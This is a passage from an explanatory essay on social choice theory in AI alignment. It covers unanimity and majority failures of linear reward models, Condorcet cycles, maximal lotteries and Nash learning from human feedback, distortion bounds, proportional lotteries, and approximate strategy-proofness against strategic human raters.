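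They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots. These theorems show that for each model of fixed size, some data set makes it fail, but not how often ordinary data would. A model flexible enough to give every answer in the data its own score would respect unanimity on those answers.

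Changing the data is more promising. Hollender and Kraiczy represent each comparison by the difference between the two answers' features. They prove that if these differences all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, linear rewards respect every unanimous preference, including those about pairs that nobody has compared. (The theorem also requires at least two voters with different directions and a convex loss that meets some mild conditions.) Under this symmetry, each voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's own weights. If θ reversed a unanimous preference, turning θ towards the direction everyone prefers would bring it closer to every voter's weights and lower everyone's loss, so θ could not be the best fit.

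Both conditions matter. Unanimity can fail if lengths vary with direction, even when all directions are equally common. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder because there are often hundreds of features, and it may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

Even this ideal data does not guarantee majority consistency, which requires that if majority preferences form a ranking the reward model can express, training produces that ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this requirement is desirable here. If 51% of votes favoured one direction and 49% another, the model would have to follow the first completely, and a shift of two percentage points would require it to switch to the second. A compromise between the two might be better.

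### The cost of imposing the axioms

Some developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Ge and colleagues show that this ensures majority consistency, but that no linear rule based only on majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity. They then construct a rule with both properties, which considers only linear rankings that respect every unanimous preference. The rule needs at least one such ranking to exist, and their assumption that every person's own ranking is linear guarantees this. The rule fills the places from the top, each time choosing, from the answers that can still go there, the one that wins the most majority contests.

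Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and ask how far the rewards must depart from linearity. They add a separate correction to each answer's linear reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, discarding enough majority preferences to break any cycles. A solution always exists, and for m answers its total correction is at most η⌊m²/4⌋, where η is the smallest gap allowed between the rewards of two answers whose order is fixed. Since the axioms concern only the order of the answers, η can be tiny.

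The difficulty is that a new answer has no correction, so only the linear part of the reward is of any use for it. The researchers therefore added a second method, which also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested both on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. The data include 2,710 elections in which five people each ranked four AI-written statements. Each trial used 500 elections and 768 features per statement, and the researchers removed the corrections before counting errors:

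| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Correction plus penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

So ordinary fitting reverses unanimous preferences on real data, though not often. The total correction was only about 0.002, far below the theoretical limit of 10 for 2,000 statements and the η the researchers used. With 768 features, a linear reward can normally produce any ranking of four statements, so the errors arise because one set of weights has to fit 500 different questions. The new methods were also faster than Bradley–Terry fitting. But the researchers counted errors on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so the results provide little evidence of how well the methods would rank new answers.

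### How often majorities cycle

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can agree with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They argue that cycles are almost inevitable when there are many answers, and prove that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. For three answers, they drew the shares of the population holding each of the six rankings at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

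Three raters with random rankings have a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle on any given three answers. If we divide n answers into n/3 separate groups of three, the chance that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3), which is 56% for 30 answers but only 0.3% for 300.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some answers are better liked than others. Each answer i has a weight λᵢ, and a person ranks the answers by repeatedly drawing one of those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. The theorem holds for any fixed number of raters, as long as there are at least three and the weights stay within fixed bounds.

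This is weaker evidence against reward models than it may seem, because a reward model can represent the population's preferences perfectly under the Luce model. In that model, a random person prefers answer i to answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of log λᵢ. The cycles come from sampling a small panel of raters, and for a fixed set of answers with different weights, they become rarer as the panel grows.

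Preferences can also contain a cycle without affecting which answer ranks first. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The fourth also has the highest Borda score, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model with an unconstrained score for each answer would give it the highest reward.

Few measurements exist of how often real preferences about AI outputs cycle, and most of them concern something other than majorities of people:

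- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the options were the models themselves. A subject counted if any three measures produced a cycle among any three models, which makes cycles easy to find.
- *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested whether individual AI judges were consistent when they compared long answers. Their judgments were cyclic in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all of them older models. Arrow's theorem assumes that each voter is consistent, so this is a separate problem from cycles among consistent voters.
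- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples from existing ratings of chatbot answers by letting a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness, decide each comparison. The researchers selected these examples because they were cyclic, so their number does not indicate how common cycles are.

A direct measurement would need several people to compare the same three or more answers to a prompt. Ordinary training data rarely include such comparisons, since each person typically judges only a few pairs. The Habermas Machine elections do include them, because all five people in a group rank the same four statements.

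## Choosing by lottery

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover rules that choose by lottery. Lotteries suit language models well because a model's policy gives a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the chatbot samples one answer each time somebody asks.

### Honest lotteries

Whether a voter gains by lying now depends on how voters compare lotteries. Under the usual definition, a random rule is strategy-proof if honesty gives every voter at least as much expected utility as any lie would, whatever the others report and for any utilities that match the voter's ranking.

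In 1977 Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof random rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ballot, and a duple rule can select only two options, which the designer fixes in advance. Shah's lecture slides *Voting III* give the example of a rule that starts with a coin toss. On heads, it picks a random voter's favourite, and on tails, it holds a majority vote between two fixed options. Not every mixture is strategy-proof, however. A rule that always selects the first voter's last choice is unilateral, but that voter can get their favourite by ranking it last.

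Duple rules are flawed because everyone may prefer some third option to both of the fixed ones. If we also require that the lottery never select an option when everyone prefers another, only random dictatorships remain when there are three or more options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein. A random dictatorship draws one voter and selects that voter's favourite. If the rule has to treat all voters alike, each has the same chance of being drawn.

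Voters have no reason to misreport their favourite under this rule. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and its first choice then becomes the outcome, so listing anything other than the true favourite can only make the outcome worse for that voter. Nobody has lasting power either, so the result is much more positive than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores everything except first choices. If a hundred raters each have a different favourite but all share the same second choice, the rule never selects that compromise. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example with five voters. Three rank A first, and the other two, whose favourites are B and C, rank A second. Random dictatorship still selects B or C two times in five. Even the voter who likes B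 best doesn't clearly benefit, because C, their last choice, is as likely to be selected as B.

Extreme tastes are also a problem for a chatbot. If one rater in a hundred likes an abusive answer best, a random dictatorship gives that answer one time in a hundred.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that developers also cannot run a random dictatorship on ordinary RLHF data. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The favourites are A and C in the first population but B and C in the second, and developers cannot distinguish the two populations from anonymous pairwise comparisons, however many they collect.

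### Maximal lotteries

A different lottery needs only pairwise comparisons. Let M(x, y) be the majority margin, the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over the options such that, for every distribution q,

Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of options. In other words, if we draw one option from p and one from q, the option from p does at least as well on average in a majority vote. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

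A maximal lottery is a best strategy in a two-player game. Each player names an option, and the player whose option wins the majority vote gains the margin of victory while the other loses the same amount. When three options form a cycle with equal margins, this game is rock-paper-scissors, and the best strategy is to play each option a third of the time. For the three raters from the start, the lottery therefore picks each of their three answers with probability 1/3. A best strategy always exists, it is unique if the number of voters is odd, and linear programming finds it.

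Unequal margins give unequal probabilities. In the election with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The lottery's expected margins are

- against A: 7p(C) − p(B)
- against B: p(A) − 3p(C)
- against C: 3p(B) − 7p(A)

None of these may be negative, which is possible only if all three are zero. This gives p(A) = 3/11, p(B) = 7/11 and p(C) = 1/11. In any three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability because A, the only option that beats it, loses badly to C. C gets the lowest, although it is the Borda winner and so would get the highest reward under RLHF.

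If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery selects it for certain. Adding exact duplicates of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities. Adding two paraphrases of C changed which answer had the highest Borda score, but under the maximal lottery B would stay at 7/11 and the three versions of C would share 1/11. However, Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change the lottery no matter how similar they are.

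### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Even with lotteries, Arrow's impossibility holds when there are at least four options and people judge lotteries by expected utility. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017; published in *Econometrica* in 2020) shows that the impossibility disappears under pairwise comparison preferences, where a person prefers lottery p to lottery q if p is more likely to give them the better outcome. For example, someone who ranks four options A, B, C, D from best to worst would prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to getting B for certain.

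The domain includes every ranking of the options and restricts only how people extend those rankings to lotteries. Brandl and Brandt prove that, on any sufficiently varied domain with at least four options, a rule can treat all voters equally and satisfy Pareto and independence only if people have preferences of this kind. They also prove that, with at least five options, exactly one rule meets these conditions. It ranks lottery p above lottery q if a random voter is more likely to prefer a draw from p to a draw from q than the reverse. Its top-ranked lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

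The escape also requires dropping Arrow's social ordering condition, so the collective preference may contain cycles. Brandl and Brandt replace transitivity with continuity and convexity, which roughly mean that small changes to a lottery don't reverse a strict preference and that mixing lotteries preserves preferences. These properties guarantee a best lottery on every menu, so the group can always choose one, even when cycles prevent it from ranking them all.

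Individual preferences over lotteries can be cyclic too. Take a person who ranks the options A, B, C, D and consider three lotteries:

- p: C for certain
- q: A with probability 2/5, D with probability 3/5
- r: B with probability 3/5, D with probability 2/5

The person prefers p to q, because q gives D with probability 3/5. They prefer q to r, because q does better with probability 10/25 and worse with probability 9/25. But they prefer r to p, because r gives B with probability 3/5. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people show such cyclic preferences, and argue that economists have overrated transitivity.

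A more serious problem is that pairwise comparison preferences ignore how much better or worse one option is than another. Suppose a user ranks a correct medical answer first, a vague one second and a dangerously wrong one last. With these preferences, the user would choose a 51% chance of the correct answer and a 49% chance of the dangerous one over the certainty of the vague answer, a gamble few patients would accept. If preferences follow expected utility instead, Arrow's other conditions are compatible only if each person sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. The rule is then approval voting, which counts how many people find each option acceptable.

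### Lying to a maximal lottery

Maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof. Brandt and colleagues show this with five voters:

- Voters 1 and 2: A, B, C
- Voters 3 and 4: B, C, A
- Voter 5: C, A, B

A beats B by 1, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 1, so the lottery selects A with probability 3/5 and B and C with probability 1/5 each. If voter 4 instead submits C, A, B, the margins become 3, 1 and 1, and the lottery selects C with probability 3/5. This moves two fifths of the probability from voter 4's last choice, A, to their second choice, C, which is a gain however they compare lotteries.

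Brandt and colleagues prove that if a lottery rule always elects the majority winner (the option that beats every other one) when there is one, some voter can sometimes gain by lying, even if everyone has pairwise comparison preferences. The proof requires at least four options and an odd number of voters, at least five. So although random dictatorship escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and maximal lotteries escape Arrow's theorem on a restricted domain, no single rule combines the strategy-proofness of random dictatorship with the guarantee of electing a majority winner that maximal lotteries provide. With only three options, picking the majority winner if there is one and otherwise giving each option a one-third chance is strategy-proof for pairwise comparison preferences, as long as there are no tied majorities.

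The incentive to lie is weaker if the honest ballots produce a majority winner. In an earlier example, three people had the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, B, A. The third could replace the winner B with a cycle by submitting C, A, B. Under a maximal lottery, this lie gives each option a one-third chance of winning. The liar is then as likely to get something worse than B as something better, so they gain nothing under pairwise comparison preferences. They would still gain in expected utility if they like C much more than B and B only slightly more than A.

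### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023 as an alternative to RLHF. Developers fit a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people choose the first, whereas the reward model in RLHF scores each answer separately. They then train a policy to win as often as possible against the policy that is hardest for it to beat. In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself.

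Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the target of this training is a maximal lottery.

1. Let S(x, y) be the probability that a random person chooses answer x over answer y. If people who are indifferent choose at random, this is the share who prefer x plus half the share who are indifferent.
2. The majority margin, as a share of the population, is S(x, y) − S(y, x). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the margin equals 2S(x, y) − 1.
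3. A policy's win rate is the average of S over the answers that it and its opponent produce. By step 2, this is one half plus half the expected margin, so the policy with the best worst-case win rate also has the best worst-case margin.
4. The game is symmetric, so the best policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Its expected margin is therefore never negative, which is the definition of a maximal lottery.

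The match is exact for a single prompt with finitely many answers, if the policy can take any form and there is no penalty for drifting from the original model. The usual penalty pulls the result towards what the original model tended to produce. The first step can also fail, for example if indifferent people tend to click the first answer, though randomising the order helps. A company also removes the lottery if it sets its chatbot to always return the most likely answer.

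Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with a prompt asking for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated populations. They trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with a self-play method from the Nash learning family.

- *Majority.* Two fifths of the population ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. Red has the highest Borda score, and RLHF produced red almost every time. Self-play produced blue, the majority's favourite, almost every time.
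- *Irrelevant option.* Without green, both methods produced blue. Adding green switched RLHF from blue to red but did not affect self-play.
- *Cycle.* With three equal groups in a cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time. RLHF settled on one colour, which happened to be green.

These results show that training can reach the theoretical target when there are only three one-word answers and the preferences are known, but not that people would be happier with the result. In the first experiment, two fifths of the population get their least favourite colour every time, although red is nobody's last choice.

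### Distortion

Whether red or blue is the better answer there depends on how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a training method can lose by not knowing this. A method's distortion is the worst-case value, over all possible populations, of

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility of the trained policy).

A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means users may get only a third of what they could have had. Unlike an axiom, which a rule either satisfies or violates, distortion measures how bad the violation can get.

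The measure assumes that each user assigns each answer a utility between 0 and 1, and that we can average these numbers across users, so a gain of 0.1 counts the same whoever receives it. Arrow refused to compare utilities between people in this way. The average also ignores how utility is spread. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to every user, and another is worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, so the measure rates them equally.

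#### What β means

Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model. A user with utilities u chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so β measures how closely choices follow utilities. If one answer is worth 1 to a user and the other 0, the user picks the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99.3% of the time when β = 5. If the gap is only 0.1, the 99.3% falls to 62%.

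Comparisons show how much people care only because people make more of these mistakes when they care less. Without the mistakes, the worst-case loss of any voting rule would grow with the number of options. The bounds below are reassuring only if β is moderate.

Even with the mistakes, some information is lost, because σ flattens out as the utility gap grows. Suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of users value one special answer at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The few who care choose the special answer almost every time, while the many who barely care choose against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects almost exactly cancel, so every comparison is close to an even split. With the shares adjusted slightly to make the splits exact, and one comparison per user, no method can tell which answer is special.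 Yet its average utility is about 0.025 and that of the others is about 0.01. When there are many answers, a method will almost always miss the special one, and its distortion is at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5, and very close to β/2 for larger values.

#### Nash learning and RLHF compared

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning matches this bound exactly, so no method does better in the worst case with one comparison per user. They compare it with RLHF and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis:

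| Method | No limit on drift from the original model | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially in β, or without bound |

The "without bound" case arises when developers choose the two answers in a comparison jointly instead of drawing each independently.

The proof for Nash learning is short. Let U be the average utility of a policy. Because σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens towards both ends, the rate at which policy π beats policy π′ satisfies

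win rate − 1/2 ≤ β(U(π)/4 − k·U(π′)), with k = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The right-hand side is therefore at least zero for that opponent, so the best average utility is at most 1/(4k) times the Nash policy's average utility. The formula above gives the same ratio.

RLHF can do much worse when a limit on drift rules out the answer that most people want. Suppose β = 5 and there are three answers, with these utilities:

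| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The original model almost never produces C, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that, so the choice is between A and B. A is better, with an average utility of 0.194 against 0.03. But if almost all the comparisons are with C, the reward model mainly learns how often A and B beat C. A beats C 3.2% of the time and B does 3.6% of the time, because the small group chooses B over C almost every time. B therefore gets the higher reward, and RLHF trains the model to produce it. Nash learning compares only policies that the limit allows, so it compares A with B directly and favors A. The problem grows quickly with β, and a similar example with β = 10 allows a ratio of about 640.

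This construction depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model tends to give. When the two match, Gölz and colleagues know only that RLHF's distortion under a drift limit is at least about β for large β. They leave open how much higher it can be. Developers could reduce the mismatch by asking people to compare answers that the current model actually produces.

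They could also collect more information. The limit of about β/2 applies to every method only if each user makes a single comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person reveal enough about the mix of preferences to optimise any measure of welfare. Response times may help too, since people tend to decide faster when they care more.

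### Near-ties and minorities

Nash learning can be unstable. If 50.1% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the maximal lottery always selects A. If two people in a thousand then switch from A to B, it always selects B. Kim and colleagues raise this objection and a related one, that a minority may get nothing even if it makes up 49.9% of the population. Ordinary RLHF has both problems too, unless the penalty for drift is strong enough to make the outcome less all-or-nothing.

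They propose that each answer's probability should roughly match the share of people who like it best. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal these shares, but they do set upper limits. Everyone whose favourite is A also prefers A to B, so the share whose favourite is A can't exceed the share who prefer A to B, or to any other answer. Let uᵢ be answer i's lowest win rate against any other answer. The method then gives answer i the probability

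π(i) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m).

In the election with 23 voters, the lowest win rates are 8/23 for A, 11/23 for B and 10/23 for C, so the probabilities are 8/29, 11/29 and 10/29. The lotteries differ considerably:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Random dictatorship | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Population-proportional | 28% | 38% | 34% |

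Each answer's probability is at least 1/(u₁ + … + u_m) times its true share of first choices. Here the guarantee is 79%, which A barely meets. With two answers, the method matches the shares exactly, so a change of 0.2 percentage points in opinion changes the output by the same amount.

The method limits what a group can gain by lying, though it is not strategy-proof. A group with share w of the population can raise its favourite answer's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, and often much less. RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit.

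Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If one answer beats all others, majority rule requires the policy to produce it every time, while proportionality requires the policy to give some probability to every answer that is someone's favourite. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter that shifts probability towards answers with high uᵢ. At one extreme the method is fully proportional, and at the other it always selects a majority winner if there is one.

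They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people preferred each policy's choice to a random film. They also gave each policy a proportionality score by dividing the probability that the policy chose each film by the share of people who ranked it first, then taking the lowest result.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality score |
|---|---|---|
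| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional extreme | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Majority extreme | 0.778 | 0 |

The score is strict, because a policy gets zero if it leaves out even one film that somebody likes best. Still, proportionality clearly lowered the win rate here, bringing it most of the way back to the 0.5 of random choice.

The trade-off was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on answers in different styles. The proportional method scored 0.50 and had a win rate of 0.84 against the original model, compared with 0.38 and 0.85 for DPO. For answers at different levels of expertise, the two methods performed almost equally on both measures. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the outputs in these tests, which the researchers say added noise.

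Proportional answers make most sense for matters of taste. On a factual question with two possible answers, if 10% of raters prefer the false answer, the lottery gives that answer 10% of the time. A lottery also doesn't match answers to users, so those in the minority mostly get the majority's answer, and those in the majority sometimes get the minority's. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train several policies for different viewpoints and give each user the one closest to their stated preferences. This serves both groups better if users care mainly about their own answers, but it can reinforce their existing beliefs.

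## Approximate strategy-proofness

A designer who cannot have a good rule that is also strategy-proof can try to approximate one in two ways. The first is to require exact strategy-proofness and look for the lottery whose results are closest to those of a good rule. The second is to start from a good rule, add some randomness, and tolerate small gains from lying.

### Honest rules that approximate good ones

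Many voting rules give each option a score and elect the option with the highest score. Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, asked what fraction of the highest score a strategy-proof randomized rule can guarantee on average, whatever the ballots.

For rules that award points by position, Procaccia's lottery draws one voter at random and then selects an option with probability proportional to the points on that voter's ballot. Each option's chance of winning is therefore proportional to its total score. In the election with 23 voters, the Borda scores of A, B and C were 20, 24 and 25, so they win with probabilities of 29%, 35% and 36%. The winner's expected score is 23.2, which is 93% of C's score. This is only slightly better than picking an option at random without looking at the ballots, which gives an expected score of 23, or 92%.

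The guarantees for m options depend on the rule:

| Rule to approximate | Honest lottery | Guaranteed share of the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | A random voter's favourite | Of order 1/√m |
| Borda | A random voter's options, weighted by points | Just over 1/2 |
| Copeland (most head-to-head wins) | Majority vote between two random options | Just over 1/2 |
| Maximin (best worst head-to-head result) | None that helps | Essentially nothing |

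For plurality, the expected vote count of the lottery's winner can be as low as two thirds of the leader's with four options and 18% of the leader's with 100. Procaccia proved that no strategy-proof lottery does substantially better in any of these cases.

The Borda limit is the most discouraging, because choosing an option at random already achieves half the maximum score. To prove the limit, Procaccia hides one special option at a random place among the top √m positions of every ballot and rotates the other options through the remaining places. The special option then gets almost the maximum score, and the others get about half of it. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategy-proof lottery can only mix rules that use only one ballot with rules that choose between two fixed options. The special option can't be identified from one ballot, and two fixed options probably don't include it, so the lottery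 nearly always selects an option with about half the maximum score.

### Good rules that are nearly honest

Tolerating small gains from lying does not help a deterministic rule. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a lie changes the winner from a voter's second choice to their first. That voter may value the first at 1 and the second at almost 0, and so gain almost 1 by lying. A deterministic rule that is not strategy-proof is therefore not ε-strategy-proof for any ε below 1. *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* (Birrell and Pass, 2011) avoids this problem by adding enough randomness that no single ballot can change any candidate's chance of winning by much.

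One of their methods uses the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar developed in work on data privacy. Suppose 1,000 people each vote for one option. An option with s votes gets weight e^(εs/2), where ε = 0.02, and wins with probability proportional to its weight. Changing one ballot changes an option's total by at most one vote, and so changes its weight by a factor of at most e^0.01. The sum of all the weights also changes by at most this factor, so no probability changes by a factor of more than e^0.02, or about 1.02. Since utilities are at most 1, lying can raise a voter's expected utility by at most about 0.02.

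An option that is 600 votes ahead of another is e^6, or about 403, times likelier to win. If A has 800 votes, B has 200 and C has none, A wins 99.7% of the time. But if A has 550 and B has 450, A wins only 73% of the time. A long list of options also reduces the leader's chance of winning. With 800 votes for A, 200 for B and 3,000 other answers that nobody voted for, A wins only about half the time, because those 3,000 together are slightly likelier to win than A. A language model can produce far more answers than that, so a developer would have to draw up a shortlist first.

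To cover every voting rule, including those without scores, Birrell and Pass measure an option's distance from winning by the number of ballots that would have to change for it to win. A lead of 600 votes counts as a distance of 300, because each changed ballot can move a vote from one option to the other. In a second method, an option's weight falls linearly with this distance and reaches zero, so options far from winning are never chosen. For an election with 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001, they calculate that the chosen option is always within 12,500 ballots of winning. No method of this kind can always pick the exact winner with high probability, because near a tie a single ballot can change the winner.

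The smallest useful ε is of order 1/n for n voters. Suppose that, of 1,000 voters, 400 choose A, 300 choose B and 300 choose C, and the lottery may never elect an option that needs 50 or more changed ballots to win. It must elect A, because B and C each need 50. If 200 of C's supporters then switch to B one at a time, B ends with 500 votes and A needs 50 changed ballots, so the lottery must elect B. B's probability rises from 0 to 1 over the 200 switches, so at least one switch raises it by 1/200 or more. The lottery can't elect C at any stage, so if the voter who makes that switch likes B almost as much as C and dislikes A, this lie gains them about 0.005.

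Birrell and Pass also state a more general theorem, that with k options every ε-strategy-proof rule with ε below 1/(nk³) is one of Gibbard's mixtures. This is slightly too strong, because a rule that follows one fixed voter with probability 1 − ε and otherwise holds a plurality vote is ε-strategy-proof for any ε but is not such a mixture. The exception has little practical value, since that rule is almost a dictatorship.

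The guarantee is also much weaker against groups. In the example with ε = 0.02, fifty voters acting together could change probabilities by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7.

### Large populations

Birrell and Pass require honesty to be nearly the best choice whatever the other ballots are. Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, relax this by assuming that a participant knows only how likely other people are to make each report, that these reports are independent, and that every report is possible. A rule is strategy-proof in the large if, for any such probabilities, the expected gain from lying falls to zero as the population grows.

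Auctions of many identical items, such as government bonds, show the difference. If all winners pay the same market-clearing price, a bidder in a large auction hardly affects that price and may as well bid honestly. If winners pay their own bids, anyone who values the item well above the clearing price should bid less than that value, no matter how many others take part. Only the first auction is strategy-proof in the large, but it can still fail the stricter test. If there are two items per bidder and everyone else wants exactly two at $100 each, a bidder who asks for one instead of two lowers the price to zero. Real bidders are unlikely to know they are in this situation.

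Azevedo and Budish found that this criterion matches experience. The mechanisms that people have demonstrably manipulated in large markets, such as pay-as-bid auctions and Boston's former school-choice system, all fail it.

They also prove that a mechanism passes if it treats participants alike and nobody prefers what another participant receives. In a vote everyone gets the same outcome, so any voting rule that treats voters alike passes, including the Borda count. The same goes for training a single chatbot for everyone, provided the possible outcomes and preferences are finite and fixed. But this is a weak reason for confidence, because in a large electorate an honest vote hardly matters either. Even a slight motive to lie, such as loyalty to a party, could outweigh the incentive to vote honestly.

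*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) criticises all guarantees of this kind for limiting gains one person at a time and assuming everyone is content with a nearly optimal strategy. If thousands of people each pursue a tiny gain, together they may change the outcome completely. The paper proposes a stricter standard, which requires a high probability that honesty is exactly optimal for everyone at once.

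### How often the impossibility theorems apply

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem show only that at least one failure exists. Mathematicians have since proved versions that put a lower bound on how common failures are.

In 2002 Gil Kalai studied rules that satisfy independence exactly but may produce cyclic collective preferences. He assumed three options and voters who each pick one of the six rankings at random. If a cycle appears with probability less than ε, the rule must agree with a dictator in all but a fraction Kε of cases, where K is a constant. Kalai's result covers only balanced rules, which don't favour either option in a pair on average. Elchanan Mossel removed that condition and allowed any number of options in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009), but with a weaker bound on disagreement with the dictator. Unbalanced rules require an extra exception, since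 a rule that always ranks one of three options last avoids cycles without a dictator. Nathan Keller tightened the bound in *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010).

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) uses these results to study lying. It replaces one voter's ballot in a random set of ballots with another random one, and considers the probability that this voter gains. If a rule's outcome would have to change in at least a fraction ε of cases to make it a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners, then these probabilities, summed over all voters, are at least Cε⁶. The constant C is extremely small, but for rules that treat all options alike the bound improves to C′ε² with a reasonable constant.

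Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, extended this to any number of options k. They proved that at least a fraction

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶)

of all combinations of rankings give some voter a reason to lie. With 1,000 voters, three options and ε = 0.1, this is about one in 10³³⁴. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise the numbers. They wanted to show that the fraction shrinks only polynomially as n and k grow, which matters for the idea of protecting elections by making profitable lies hard to compute. A computer that tries random small changes to a ballot will find a profitable lie with a probability that is also at least polynomial.

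These theorems are consistent with the positive results because the theorems measure how often lying helps, while ε limits how much it helps. Under the exponential mechanism, someone who supports the third-placed option and likes the second-placed one almost as much can usually gain by switching their support to the second. But with the earlier numbers, the gain is never more than about 0.02.

The large-population results depend on both how often a voter can gain by lying and how much the voter gains. Friedgut and colleagues point out that under plurality with n voters, each voter can profitably lie in at most a fraction of order 1/√n of cases. The expected gain therefore falls to zero as n grows, even if a successful lie gains the voter a lot. Their own lower bound on manipulability applies to the total over all voters, so somebody may often be able to manipulate the result even though each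 individual rarely can.

The theorems also assume that every ranking is equally likely. Friedgut and colleagues note that no such theorem can hold for every distribution of votes, since a distribution could include only votes where lying doesn't help. When there are many options, very few rankings are single-peaked, so a theorem about random rankings implies almost nothing about voters who all have single-peaked preferences.

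### A strategic rater in RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply both kinds of approximation to raters who want to steer a model. As in linear social choice, each of k raters has their own weights on d known features of an answer. Each rater labels n pairs of answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater chooses false weights and uses them to label the pairs. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility.

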